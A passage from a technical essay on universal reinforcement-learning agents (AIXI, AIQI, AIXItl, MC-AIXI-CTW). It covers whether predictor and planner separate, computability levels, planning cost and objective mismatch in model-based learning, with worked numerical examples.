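where $\delta_l$ is the average one-step gap $l$ steps ahead along the most damaging course of action, and $L=N-H+1$. An agent that can hardly gain from changing any single action in the near future can hardly gain from changing all of them.

In the numerical example, $L$ is 39. The limited horizon, rounding and random exploration together add at most 0.006 to each one-step gap, or 0.06 to the total. Everything beyond 39 steps adds at most 0.02, which leaves 0.02 for prediction errors. With two actions, a particular sequence of 39 random choices has probability about $10^{-129}$, so the proof requires on-policy predictions accurate to better than one part in $10^{128}$. Bayesian learning eventually reaches this accuracy, but the theorem does not specify when.

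AIXI doesn't meet this standard, since no deterministic policy is strongly $\varepsilon$-optimal in all computable environments for any $\varepsilon$ below 1/4. AIQI succeeds because of its exploration rather than its lack of a model, since Self-AIXI gets the same kind of guarantee from the same exploration. AIQI also has the usual drawbacks of exploration, since its exploration rate never falls and it is as likely to try a fatal action as a harmless one.

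### Learning from someone else's behaviour

AIQI and AIXI differ when the data come from another agent. A policy is self-optimising if, in every environment of the class, it can take over the history that another policy $\pi'$ has produced and approach the best possible value. By the self-optimising theorem, AIXI has this property as long as some policy does.

Kim and Lee prove that AIQI can lack the property even when it is easy to achieve. The environment in their Theorem 4.10 consists of short episodes. For example, each episode could have two steps, with a discount factor of 1/2 and a tolerance of $\varepsilon=0.1$. The agent receives a reward only at the end of each episode. The reward is 1 if it chooses action 1 twice, 0 if it starts with action 1 and then does something else, and 0.2 if it starts with any other action, whatever it does next.

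The policy $\pi'$ chooses its first action at random. After starting with action 1, it repeats the action only 10% of the time. AIQI watches this for a long time and learns what usually happens:

| First action | Final reward under the observed policy | Average, which AIQI learns | Final reward with the best second action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action 1 | 1 in 10% of episodes, otherwise 0 | 0.1 | 1 |
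| Any other | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

The discount and the scaling reduce AIQI's estimates to a quarter of these averages but don't change their order. If $M$ is above 40, the estimates still differ after rounding. When AIQI takes over, it therefore starts with action 1 only when exploring at random. A planner with the right model of the environment starts with action 1 and repeats it. Kim and Lee calculate that AIQI's shortfall is at least 0.175, which is above the tolerance of 0.1.

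AIQI's estimates are correct for an agent that behaves like $\pi'$ after its first action. Starting with action 1 is worth 0.1 to such an agent. But once AIQI is in control, it no longer behaves like $\pi'$, because it would repeat action 1 whenever it had started with it. A predictor that averaged past returns would be slow to reflect this change. Suppose its average already included 1,000 episodes that began with action 1, and that AIQI repeats the action 95% of the time. The average would pass 0.2 only after another 134 such episodes. If random exploration starts 5% of episodes with action 1, collecting those 134 would take about 2,700 episodes overall.

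Self-AIXI also fails in this example, despite having a perfectly good model of the environment, so the example doesn't show that an agent needs a model to learn from another agent's data. Self-AIXI treats all the actions in its history as its own, so its self-model predicts that it will repeat action 1 only 10% of the time, and it also values starting with action 1 at 0.1. Catt and colleagues prove that Self-AIXI is self-optimising, but their proof assumes that the behaviour its self-model predicts is already about as good as that of a self-optimising policy. They have not yet found an interesting class of environments and policies that satisfies all the proof's conditions.

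Q-learning has no model and would choose correctly here, as long as it could see the first action when choosing the second. It values a first action by assuming the best second action will follow, whereas AIQI assumes the typical one. This works when observations contain everything relevant about the current situation, but AIXI's setting doesn't guarantee that. So the essential step is to compare against behaviour that nobody has shown yet. In general environments, the only known way to do this is to plan with a model.

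The model can also be used to plan for a new goal, which AIQI's return-predictor can't do. Suppose a lamp in the two-step environment shines green or red depending on the first action, and the colour has never affected the reward. AIXI's mixture still predicts the colour, because the colour is part of the percept. If the designer now wants as much green light as possible, a planner can use the same mixture for that goal. AIQI's predictor outputs only returns, and the shortest program that predicts them doesn't need to include the lamp. What AIQI has learned depends on both its goal and its policy.

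### A model hidden in the policy

In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) seem to contradict Kim and Lee's conclusion. They prove that any agent that can achieve a wide enough range of multi-step goals must have learned a model of its environment, however its designers built or trained it.

Richens and colleagues consider environments with finitely many states, which the agent observes fully. The rules never change, and the agent can get from any state to any other. Its goals are made up of subgoals, such as "reach the workshop, then press the switch". A goal may also offer alternatives, such as repairing a machine or finding an engineer. The depth $n$ of a goal is the number of subgoals in its longest sequence. For every goal up to depth $n$, the agent's chance of success must be at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible chance.

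The proof works by asking the agent to choose between two alternatives and inferring which one it is more likely to achieve. Suppose we want to know how often a sticky door opens when a robot pushes it. We could offer the robot a choice between two goals for its next 100 pushes: the door opens more than $r$ times, or it opens at most $r$ times. If the robot bets on "more than 69" but not on "more than 70", the door must open on about 70% of pushes. With enough such questions, we can reconstruct the probability $P$ of every transition from the robot's choices alone. The estimate $\hat P$ satisfies

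$$\big|\hat P-P\big|\le\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

For a transition with probability 1/2 and an agent with $\delta=0.1$, the error is at most 0.075 if the agent can handle goals of depth 101, and at most 0.0075 at depth 10,001. Even an agent that often fails must have an accurate model if it can pursue long enough goals. Rare transitions are an exception, because their relative error can be large.

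The result doesn't hold for agents that only pursue immediate outcomes. Richens and colleagues constructed a short-sighted agent whose choices are optimal whatever the transition probability is, so that probability can't be inferred from them. They also tested the method on agents trained in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. These agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption, but the average error of the recovered model still fell roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the claim to partially observed environments.

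The two theorems are compatible because they concern different kinds of agent.

| | Kim and Lee | Richens and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Environment | Any in a very broad class, possibly never in the same state twice | Finite, fully observed, with fixed rules and no dead ends |
| Goals | One reward signal | Every goal up to depth $n$, on request |
| Required performance | Near-optimal value in the limit, along the agent's own history | A minimum success rate for each goal |
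| Conclusion | The agent needs no explicit model | The agent's choices determine an accurate model |

A policy for a single goal may contain very little information about the world. In the two-step environment, always choosing action 1 is the best policy whether the other actions give a reward of 0.2 or 0.7, so we can't infer that reward from the policy. Richens and colleagues note that we need to see an agent pursue several goals to recover its environment's rules.

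We could turn AIQI into a general agent by including a goal in each observation and rewarding it for success. If it became competent at each of these goals in an environment of the kind Richens and colleagues consider, we could recover the transition probabilities from its preferred actions. AIQI would then contain a model of the world, although no part of it predicts percepts. Kim and Lee's theorem alone doesn't guarantee this competence, because an agent can keep its overall value high and still fail at goals that rarely come up.

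Much of the disagreement is therefore about what counts as a model. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that researchers use "world model" for anything from a learned simulator to a video generator, and that even a policy can be seen as implicitly containing one. An explicit model is a part of the agent that takes a history and an action and returns probabilities for what happens next. An agent has an implicit model if its policy contains enough information to reconstruct those probabilities. A table that lists the right action for every goal and situation would have an implicit model, even though no part of it makes predictions.

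An implicit model is still a substantial requirement. In 1970, Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published a much-cited theorem that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. Richens and colleagues object that it shows only that the regulator's policy is deterministic, which is true even of a policy that does the same thing in every state. Their own theorem requires the policy to contain the actual probabilities, but they say it doesn't show whether the agent uses this information to plan. The theorem establishes that a broadly competent agent must know a lot about its world, but not whether that knowledge forms a separate part of the agent.

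### Why behaviour can't settle the question

Leike and Hutter's Corollary 9 limits what anyone can learn about an agent's design by watching it. For any deterministic policy $\pi$ and a finite lifetime of $m$ steps, there is a universal prior under which AIXI behaves exactly like $\pi$ for all $m$ steps.

This dogmatic prior makes AIXI follow $\pi$ as long as $\pi$'s value under the ordinary mixture $\xi$ exceeds a small number $\varepsilon$. In a finite lifetime, only finitely many histories can occur, and $\pi$ has positive value after each of them, so we can set $\varepsilon$ below the lowest of these values. If the lowest is 0.001 and $\varepsilon$ is 0.0005, following $\pi$ is always worth at least 0.001 and departing from it is worth less than 0.0005.

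Leike and Hutter give a similar result for infinite lifetimes in Corollary 8. For any computable policy and any margin, some universal prior makes AIXI's value differ from the policy's by less than that margin in every environment. With discounting, AIXI only has to copy the policy until the remaining rewards hardly matter.

These results apply to AIQI too. It acts randomly some of the time, but becomes a deterministic policy if we fix its random numbers in advance. For a lifetime of a million steps, some version of AIXI would then respond to every possible sequence of percepts just as AIQI does, even though AIQI, unlike AIXI, doesn't predict percepts or plan over them.

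Questioning the agent about many goals, as Richens and colleagues do, doesn't avoid this problem. The questions and answers are part of a history like any other, so a dogmatic AIXI could imitate the robot with the sticky door and give the same answers. The method would recover the true probability that the door opens. But the model this AIXI plans with would assign overwhelming probability to all reward ending after any departure from the robot's policy. Richens and colleagues accept that their method recovers the environment's real rules and not necessarily the model that produces the agent's choices.

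Such priors are arguably far-fetched, especially when $\pi$ is complicated, and anyone willing to rule them out can learn something from behaviour. For instance, we could show an unknown agent many two-step episodes in which another agent rarely repeated action 1, then see how the unknown agent starts its own first episode. Starting with action 1 would suggest that it considers the best continuation, while avoiding action 1 would suggest that it relies on typical returns. But this behaviour is evidence only if we also assume something about the agent's prior.

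### Evidence from inside the agent

For stronger evidence, we have to examine how the agent works. This is easy with AIXI and AIQI because we have their definitions. With a trained neural network, researchers look for a relation between the network's internal activity and the state of the world. In one well-known case, they read the position on a game board from the activity of a network that had learned only to predict moves. They then changed the activity to represent a different position and checked whether the network's moves changed to match.

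Richens and colleagues point out two weaknesses of this approach. Researchers usually train a second program, called a probe, to read the network, and it can be unclear whether the knowledge is in the network or in the probe. Showing that an agent represents the current state also doesn't show that it can predict what an action would do. Richens and colleagues suspect, too, that the experiments that alter the representation are partly circular, since expecting the agent to adapt sensibly comes close to assuming that it has a model. But examining an agent's internal activity can reveal knowledge that doesn't show in its behaviour. An agent that understands its world but plans badly might fail to achieve the goals that Richens and colleagues' method relies on.

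None of these experiments directly tests whether the model is a separate part. An engineer could test this by replacing the goal and leaving everything else alone. In the environment with the lamp, the engineer would tell the planner to maximise green light and allow the agent no further experience. If the agent immediately chose the actions that turn the lamp green, it must have learned about the lamp independently of its old goal. AIQI has no prediction about the lamp to connect to the new goal, so the engineer would have to retrain its predictor.

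## How hard each half of AIXI is to compute

Replacing an agent's goal without changing its knowledge requires a predictor and a planner that can both run on a real computer. AIXI's predictor is uncomputable and its planner depends on the predictor, so neither can. But some uncomputable problems are harder than others, so we can still ask how hard each part is alone and how much harder the two are together.

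### A ladder of uncomputable problems

A problem is computable if some program always stops with the right answer. The best-known uncomputable problem is the halting problem, which is to decide whether a given program will ever stop. We can still run the program and answer "no" until it stops and "yes" from then on, so the answer changes at most once. Similarly, a number is approximable from below if some program can produce rising lower bounds that approach it, even though we may not be able to tell how close each bound is.

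The next hardest problems are limit-computable, which means a program's outputs may go up and down but eventually settle on the answer. Leike compares such a program to an "anytime algorithm", which we can stop at any time to get a preliminary answer. An ordinary computer's outputs may never settle for still harder problems, such as whether a program stops on every one of infinitely many inputs.

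Logicians call this ladder the arithmetical hierarchy. Level 1 is computable, level 2 is limit-computable, and approximation from below falls between them. Level 3 is limit-computable with a halting oracle, which solves the halting problem for ordinary programs. Level 4 requires a stronger oracle, which solves the halting problem for machines that have the first oracle. *On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) argues that an ideal agent should be no higher than level 2, because an ideal that no computer can approximate is useless as a guide to practical research.

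### Where the predictor stands

We can approximate Solomonoff's probability $M(x)$ from below by running all programs in parallel and adding $2^{-\ell(p)}$ whenever a program $p$ prints $x$. To predict the next symbol, however, we need a ratio such as $M(x1)/M(x)$, and our estimates of both terms keep growing.

Suppose the first program to print $x$ has 3 bits and continues with a 1. Our estimate of the probability that the next symbol is 1 is then (1/8)/(1/8) = 1. Later a 2-bit program prints $x$ followed by 0, and the estimate drops to (1/8)/(3/8) = 1/3. Another 3-bit program then prints $x$ followed by 1, which raises it to (2/8)/(4/8) = 1/2. The estimates converge, but we never know how close they are to the limit, so Solomonoff's predictions are at level 2.

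Solomonoff's predictions can't be at level 1, because they aren't computable. If $M$ were computable, a program could calculate it and always print the symbol that $M$ made less likely. The first $t$ symbols would then have probability at most $2^{-t}$ under $M$. But the sequence would be computable, so that probability could never fall below some fixed positive weight.

The treatment of missing probability also affects how hard the predictions are to compute. Rescaling the probabilities so that they add up to one leaves the predictions at level 2. We could instead count only programs that print forever, but we would have to know which programs those are, and this version of Solomonoff's prior reaches level 3 on some reference machines. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015) gives the levels of these versions.

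### What planning adds

If the agent knows a computable environment, planning is computable as long as we accept an action whose value is within some small $\varepsilon$ of the best. With discounting, the rewards beyond a certain step are worth less than $\varepsilon/2$, so the planner can ignore them and do a finite calculation.

Finding the exact best action is harder because two actions may have the same value, and a program that only has approximate values can't tell a tie from a tiny difference. Leike and Hutter show that breaking ties can add one level, from level 1 to level 2 for an agent that knows its environment and from level 2 to level 3 for AIXI.

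This qualifies Hutter's (2000) claim in *Towards a Universal Theory of Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Probability* that a program's trial outputs would eventually converge to AIXI's action. If two actions tie, the program may keep switching between them, though this matters little in practice because both are equally good. Leike and Hutter also let $\varepsilon$ shrink towards zero over time, at any computable rate, without raising the level.

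An infinite horizon can add another level of incomputability, depending on how the agent values histories that end. In his 2005 book, Hutter defined AIXI's infinite-horizon value to count only rewards from histories that continue forever. Suppose one lever gives a reward of 1, after which the environment produces no more percepts, and another gives 0.01, followed by zeros forever. Under this definition, pulling the first lever is worth nothing, so the agent pulls the second.

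Leike and Hutter prefer to count every reward the agent receives, which makes pulling left the better choice. This definition treats missing probability as the chance that the agent dies. It also makes the value easier to approximate, because when rewards are never negative, looking further ahead can only add to the total. Under the other definition, looking further ahead can also lower the total, by revealing that a history ends and cancelling its rewards.

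| Task | Level |
|---|---|
| Solomonoff's probability of a string | Between 1 and 2 |
| Solomonoff's prediction of the next symbol | 2 |
| The same prediction, counting only programs that print for ever | 3 |
| Acting within $\varepsilon$ of the best in a known, computable environment | 1 |
| Acting exactly optimally in a known, computable environment | 2 |
| AIXI within $\varepsilon$, with a finite lifetime or counting every reward | 2 |
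| AIXI exactly, with a finite lifetime or counting every reward | 3 |
| AIXI within $\varepsilon$, counting only histories that never end | 3 |
| AIXI exactly, counting only histories that never end | 4 |

The levels for agents are upper limits. Leike and Hutter proved that AIXI is uncomputable on every reference machine, but they didn't show that the exact version needs level 3 when every reward counts. For a single fixed lifetime, the best policy is a finite table, so some program contains it. The finite-lifetime entries concern one program that must work for every lifetime.

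One of their proofs uses AIXI to solve the halting problem. The environment shows the agent a program's number, $n$. If the agent pulls left, it gets a reward of 1/2. If it pulls right, the environment runs program $n$ and gives a reward of 1 when the program stops. If the program never stops, no percept arrives. The agent should therefore pull right if and only if program $n$ eventually stops.

Leike and Hutter give this environment a weight of 1/2 in the mixture, and an ordinary universal mixture a weight of 1/8. The right choice gains 1/2 in this environment, which adds 1/4 to the weighted average, and the universal mixture can offset at most 1/8. The right choice is therefore ahead by at least 1/8, so even an agent that is only within 1/9 of the best must answer correctly.

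With a sensible treatment of endings and a small tolerance, AIXI is at level 2, the same level as its predictor, so planning doesn't raise the degree of uncomputability. Changing the goal doesn't either, at least for finite horizons, since Leike finds the same levels for agents that seek information. But two problems on the same level can take very different amounts of computing time.

### The cost of looking ahead

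With $|A|$ actions and $|E|$ percepts, a planner that looks $h$ steps ahead has to consider $(|A|\,|E|)^h$ possible futures. To see what this costs, we can replace the universal mixture with one that a computer can calculate. Hutter includes only environment programs of at most $l$ bits that respond within $t$ computing steps. There are about $2^l$ of these, so the time per action is of the order

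$$(|A|\,|E|)^h\cdot 2^l\cdot t.$$

The first factor comes from planning, and the second comes from not knowing the environment. Suppose there are two actions and two percepts, $l$ is 20, $t$ is 1,000, and the computer performs a billion steps per second. Ignoring constant factors, choosing one action takes this long:

| Steps ahead | Possible futures | Known environment | Mixture of programs |
|---|---|---|---|
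| 1 | 4 | 4 microseconds | 4 seconds |
| 10 | About 1 million | 1 second | 13 days |
| 20 | About 1 trillion | 13 days | 36,500 years |

In this example, not knowing the environment multiplies the computation by $2^{20}$, as much as looking ten steps further ahead does, because $4^{10}=2^{20}$. The formula has a separate factor for each, and the total computation is their product. In pure sequence prediction the horizon is a single step, so planning adds almost no computation.

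Richer percepts make planning harder to compute. A 10-by-10 image of black or white pixels can take about $10^{30}$ forms, so an exhaustive planner couldn't look even one step ahead.

In a fully observed environment with finitely many states and fixed rules, clever algorithms can plan in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. If the agent sees only part of the state, deciding whether any plan achieves a given value over a finite horizon is PSPACE-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. Most computer scientists expect such problems to require exponential time. Leike notes that the problem is PSPACE-complete even when the agent's actions never change the hidden state, so planning can be hard even when the agent acts only to gather information. With an infinite horizon, exact planning in partially observed environments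 is undecidable.

Hutter considered building a time-limited AIXI from the restricted mixture and rejected the idea. The agent would do about as well as any exhaustive planner in the class, but would take $2^l$ times as long. In chess, an exhaustive planner with a reasonable time limit plays very poorly, so matching it would be of little use even without the $2^l$ slowdown. Limiting the programs' running time is a suitable way to make the predictor computable, but it doesn't produce a good agent.

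### AIXItl

Hutter's alternative, AIXItl, searches for good decision procedures instead of good models. It considers every program $p$ of at most $l$ bits that takes at most $t$ steps per cycle. Each program outputs an action and an estimate $w$ of its expected future reward.

A program could win any comparison by exaggerating, so AIXItl admits only programs with a proof that they never overrate themselves. For every history $h$, the claim must satisfy

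$$w^p(h)\le V^p_\xi(h),$$

where the right side is the program's true value in the universal mixture. This value is uncomputable, but a program can be provably modest without knowing it. For example, it can approximate the best value from below for a fixed number of steps and report the bound it has reached. Given enough time, such programs can make claims as close as we like to AIXI's own value.

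AIXItl works as follows:

1. It generates every string of $l_P$ bits and checks whether the string encodes a proof that some program never overrates itself. It keeps the programs that have such a proof.
2. It discards programs longer than $l$ bits.
3. It gives the history to each remaining program and runs it for up to $t$ steps. If the program doesn't finish, its claim becomes 0.
4. It takes the action proposed by the program with the highest claim.
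5. It receives the next percept and returns to step 3.

Suppose one program outputs "pull left" with a claimed value of 0.4, a second outputs "pull right" with a claimed value of 0.55, and a third runs out of time. AIXItl pulls right. At the next step it may follow a different program.

None of these steps predicts a percept or searches a tree of futures. A program may contain a model and a planner, but it may also be a table of rules or something like AIQI. The universal mixture appears only in the statement that each proof must establish. AIXItl, the first resource-bounded version of AIXI, thus uses this predictor to define which claims are valid, but has no separate components for predicting and planning.

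Hutter proves that AIXItl is "effectively more or equally intelligent" than any program within the limits on length, time and proof, meaning that its claimed value is at least as high as the other program's after every history. Each claimed value is a guaranteed minimum, so the theorem ranks programs by the value that can be proved for them. If one program has an actual value of 0.5 and a claimed value of 0.5, while another has an actual value of 0.9 but a provable minimum of only 0.3, AIXItl follows the first.

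Hutter raises this problem himself. He doubts that any sophisticated program can find good actions without somehow justifying them, but accepts that this justification may not translate into a provable bound on reward. Other programs may never overestimate their reward, yet lack a short enough proof of this. A program must also be able to continue from a situation another program created, which is difficult in the middle of a chess game, for example.

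A more obvious objection is the running time, which is about $2^l\cdot t$ steps per cycle. The horizon no longer appears in the formula because any planning must fit within a program's $t$ steps. With the numbers used above, a cycle takes about one second, but for programs of 1,000 bits the factor $2^l$ alone is about $10^{301}$.

The proof search in step 1 takes about $l_P^2\cdot 2^{l_P}$ steps. AIXItl does this only once, but Hutter expects proofs to be much longer than the programs they describe. Even with $l_P=100$ bits, or about a dozen characters of text, the search would take around $4\times10^{17}$ years at a billion steps per second.

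AIXI's definition ignores computing time, and Hutter uses the example of an encrypted message to show how much this leaves out. A short program can decrypt the message by finding the two prime factors of a large public number. AIXI needs very little experience to learn this program because it is short, even though running it could take longer than anyone could wait. AIXItl would have to find the factors during its proof search, and Hutter says no practical amount of time would be enough.

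In 2002 Hutter described a way to avoid the factor of $2^l$, but it adds an even larger one-time computation. He also suggested scaling AIXI down by restricting the mixture to a smaller class of environments. This could keep the predictor and planner separate, but the agent would no longer be universal.

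## Whether the split survives in programs that approximate AIXI

*A Monte Carlo AIXI Approximation* (Veness and colleagues, 2009) describes MC-AIXI-CTW, an agent that uses a restricted mixture and runs on an ordinary computer. It keeps AIXI's two parts, with context tree weighting (CTW) as the predictor and Monte Carlo tree search as the planner. This kind of agent later came first in Legg and Veness's intelligence test.

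### The predictor

CTW predicts a string of bits on the assumption that the next bit depends only on recent ones, up to some maximum number. Each of its hypotheses is a tree that sorts recent histories into contexts. Within each context, CTW counts how often a 0 or a 1 came next. After $a$ zeros and $b$ ones, it estimates the probability of a 1 as

$$\frac{b+\tfrac12}{a+b+1}.$$

As in Solomonoff induction, trees with shorter descriptions get more weight. If contexts can be at most one bit long, there are only two trees, each with a weight of 1/2. One uses no context, and the other uses the last bit. Suppose the string starts with 0 and continues 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0. The first tree gives this continuation a probability of 5/1024, and the second gives it 100/1024. The second tree's weight therefore rises to 20/21. The probability that the next bit is 1 is now 7/8 under the second tree and 1/2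 under the first, so the weighted average is 6/7.

Some of the experiments used contexts of 96 bits, for which the number of trees is astronomical. CTW still computes the exact average, in time proportional to the length of the context. It stores one large tree and applies the same rule at every node $n$ above the lowest level:

$$P_n=\tfrac12\,P_n^{\text{stop}}+\tfrac12\,P_{n0}\,P_{n1}.$$

The first term uses the node's own counts, and the second looks one bit further back.

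To turn CTW into a model of an environment, Veness and colleagues encode actions, observations and rewards as bits. Action bits become part of the context, but CTW doesn't count or predict them, so actions are inputs to the predictor, as they are in AIXI's mixture.

### The planner

Each simulation in the tree search starts from the real history and repeatedly chooses the action with the highest value of

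$$\frac{\hat V(ha)}{m(\beta-\alpha)}+C\sqrt{\frac{\ln T(h)}{T(ha)}}.$$

Here $\hat V(ha)$ is the average total reward in earlier simulations that took action $a$ after history $h$, $m$ is the number of steps left to plan, and rewards lie between $\alpha$ and $\beta$. $T$ counts visits, so the second term is larger for actions the search has rarely tried. Suppose $C=1$ and the search has tried one action 90 times with a scaled average of 0.6, and another 10 times with a scaled average of 0.5. Their scores are 0.83 and 1.18, so the search tries the second action next.

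After each simulated action, CTW samples a percept from its predictions. Once a simulation goes beyond the search tree built so far, it takes random actions until the horizon. With enough simulations, the estimates converge to those of expectimax.

### Where the two parts meet

The search could use any predictor that supplies percepts, but the predictor must also be able to update and restore its state during planning. CTW must update its counts after each imagined percept, or the plan would not account for what the agent could learn along the way. It must then undo these updates before the next simulation, which it can do quickly by running them in reverse. In the largest test domain, choosing one action takes 500 simulations of four steps, with 24 bits in each percept. That means up to 48,000 imagined updates, so a predictor that was slow to update or restore would be unusable there, however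 accurate it was.

MC-AIXI-CTW also needs added exploration, because it looks only 2 to 12 steps ahead and information often becomes useful later than that. Veness and colleagues therefore make the agent act at random with a probability that falls over time. In the largest domain, this probability is still 37% after 100,000 steps.

### What the agent achieved

The nine test domains include mazes, rock-paper-scissors against a predictable opponent, and a simplified form of poker. The agent starts without knowing the rules. In the Tiger domain, one door hides gold, which gives a reward of 10, and the other hides a tiger, which gives a penalty of 100. Listening carries a penalty of 1 and identifies the tiger's door correctly 85% of the time. After the agent listens once, opening the other door has an expected reward of −6.5. If it listens twice and gets the same answer, this rises to 6.7. In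 Extended Tiger, the gold gives a reward of 30, but the agent can only hear the tiger while sitting and must stand up before opening a door.

Veness and colleagues also kept the predictor but replaced the planner with a simpler one. It tries each possible first action many times, follows it with random actions, and picks the first action with the highest average reward.

| Domain | Steps of experience | Simulations per action | Average reward, tree search | Average reward, simpler planner |
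|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-dimensional maze | 5,000 | 250 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Cheese maze | 2,500 | 500 | 1.28 | 1.25 |
| Tiger | 25,000 | 25,000 | 1.12 | 1.11 |
| Extended Tiger | 50,000 | 25,000 | 3.97 | −0.97 |
| 4 × 4 grid | 25,000 | 500 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Noughts and crosses | 500,000 | 2,500 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| Rock-paper-scissors | 10,000 | 5,000 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Kuhn poker | 5,000,000 | 250 | 0.06 | 0.06 |

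The scores with tree search are close to the best possible. Replacing tree search with a simpler planner made little difference in most domains, but ruined performance in Extended Tiger. The simpler planner assumes the agent will act at random once it is standing, so standing up looks pointless. The predictor was equally good in both versions, which shows engineers can replace the planner without changing the predictor. Veness and colleagues suspect that the planner would matter more in harder domains.

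The ninth domain is a version of Pacman with about $10^{60}$ states, in which the agent sees only its immediate surroundings. It learned to avoid walls, look for food and run from ghosts, but not to chase ghosts after eating a power pill. We can't tell from its score whether CTW failed to learn what the pill does or whether a four-step plan was too short to use it. The predictor clearly limits the agent on other inputs, since "A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation" calls it unrealistic to expect this agent to cope with real images or sound.

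### The same predictor without a planner

In 2026, Kim and Lee used CTW to build a working version of AIQI, which predicts returns instead of percepts. AIQI-CTW learns with the same algorithm as MC-AIXI-CTW but doesn't search. Kim and Lee compared the two agents in three of the domains above, running each experiment with eight random seeds and plotting reward against computing time.

| Domain | MC-AIXI-CTW in 2009, near-optimal | MC-AIXI-CTW in 2026 | AIQI-CTW in 2026 |
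|---|---|---|---|
| Rock-paper-scissors | 10,000 steps, 5,000 simulations | 5,000 learning steps, 200 simulations | 100,000 learning steps |
| Kuhn poker | 5,000,000 steps, 250 simulations | 5,000 learning steps, 200 simulations | 100,000 learning steps |
| 4 × 4 grid | 25,000 steps, 500 simulations | 5,000 learning steps, 40 simulations | 100,000 learning steps |

AIQI-CTW performed best in all three domains under limited computing time, in which it could take many more steps because it chose each action quickly. But MC-AIXI-CTW had far less experience than it had needed in 2009, and fewer simulations than it had used then. Under the listed settings, it was still choosing 95% of its rock-paper-scissors actions at random when its 5,000 learning steps ended. Kim and Lee acknowledge that MC-AIXI-CTW can reach optimal performance with orders of magnitude more computation.

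The experiment therefore shows that planning takes a lot of computation, and that an agent with one fixed goal and little computing time may do better without it. It doesn't show which agent would be better with equal experience, or after a change of goal.

### Why an imperfect model can depend on the goal

A perfect model of the world is equally useful to every planner, but a program with limited memory and data will make errors, and its goal determines which errors matter.

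Suppose a robot chooses between two doors at each step. The left door gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.6, and the right door with probability 0.8. A lamp is green 90% of the time, whatever the robot does. In the training data, the robot chose the left door 95% of the time. Model A has the correct probabilities for the lamp and the left door but puts the probability of a reward from the right door at 0.5. Model B has the correct probabilities for both doors but puts the probability of a green lamp at 0.5. The table shows each model's prediction error as the extra log loss per step, in bits, compared with a perfect model.

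| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Extra loss from the lamp | 0 | 0.531 |
| Extra loss from the right door | 0.014 | 0 |
| Total extra loss | 0.014 | 0.531 |
| Door that a planner chooses | Left | Right |
| Average reward | 0.6 | 0.8 |

Model A predicts much better on average but leads to a worse plan. If the reward were instead for guessing the lamp's colour, Model A would earn 0.9 per step and Model B only 0.5. An engineer who can run only one of them has to know the goal before choosing between them.

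This problem became known as objective mismatch after *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2020), which studied it in simulated control tasks. Engineers usually trained a model to assign the data the highest possible probability, then used it to maximise a reward that had played no part in its training. *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wei, Lambert and colleagues, 2023) surveyed later work and reported that a model's accuracy often doesn't correlate with the quality of the actions chosen with it.

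More recent work still treats the problem as unsolved. *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2025) calls the objectives of the model and the policy "neither fully aligned nor fully separable". It argues that the mismatch is often acceptable in a single task, where the model can specialise in whatever the agent usually does, but becomes critical when the environment changes.

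### Planners that find the model's mistakes

A planner can make the mismatch worse, because it searches for the plan with the highest predicted reward and may find one whose reward the model overestimates. Suppose one plan has a true reward of 0.7 and all the others have 0.5. The model predicts the best plan's reward correctly, but for each of the other plans it has an independent 5% chance of predicting 0.8.

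| Other plans considered | Chance of choosing an overrated plan | Predicted reward | Actual reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| 10 | 40% | 0.74 | 0.62 |
| 100 | 99% | 0.80 | 0.50 |

The model overrates an inferior plan by only 0.015 on average, but searching more thoroughly leads to worse results. So a predictor that is good enough for a weak planner can be harmful with a strong one.

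One remedy is to train the planner to stay where the model is reliable. *Mismatched No More* (Eysenbach, Khazatsky and colleagues, 2021) trains a classifier to tell real events from the model's predictions. The model learns to make predictions that the classifier labels as real, while the policy learns to avoid situations where the predictions look unrealistic. *VPFlow* (2026), a method for reaching goals using recorded data, similarly penalises policies that stray too far from that data.

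MC-AIXI-CTW showed no clear sign of this problem. In Pacman, more simulations improved its results even though its model was imperfect. This may be because its short horizon limited how far its plans could stray from familiar situations, and its many random actions made more situations familiar.

### Models trained to get values right

Another response is to train the model only to get the values right, rather than to predict everything. Two models are value-equivalent for a set of policies and value functions if calculating values with either one gives the same results.

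Suppose an action always takes a robot to the kitchen, where its expected future reward is 1/2. A wrong model predicts that the action leads to the hall, worth 1, or the cellar, worth 0, with equal probability. The action has an expected value of 1/2 under both this model and the correct one, so the planner can use either. If the goal changes so that the kitchen is worth 1 and the other rooms are worth 0, the action's value is 1 under the correct model and 0 under the wrong one.

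With these three rooms, only the correct model gets both goals right. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes the general pattern, in which adding policies and value functions shrinks the set of equivalent models until only the true one remains. *Inverting the Bellman Equation* (2026) notes that narrowing the set to one model requires enough independent value functions and policies. Richens and colleagues' theorem similarly shows that an agent that can pursue many goals must have an accurate model.

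MuZero, which DeepMind published in 2020, is the best-known system of this kind. It keeps the tree search, but its model predicts abstract internal states instead of boards or screens. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* lists three training targets for it: the next reward, the value of the position, and the policy that the tree search recommends. The model therefore learns partly from the planner's output, and engineers can't finish training it before they choose a goal.

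Veness and colleagues had tried a smaller step in this direction. They trained a CTW-based predictor on the actions the search chose, then used its predictions in place of the random actions in the simulations. This improved the search in the cheese maze, with similar results in other domains.

In *VPFlow*, a predicted situation only has to have the same value as the real one for a given goal. The value function takes the goal as an input, so the model is less closely tied to one reward than MuZero's is.

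### Other ways to move the boundary

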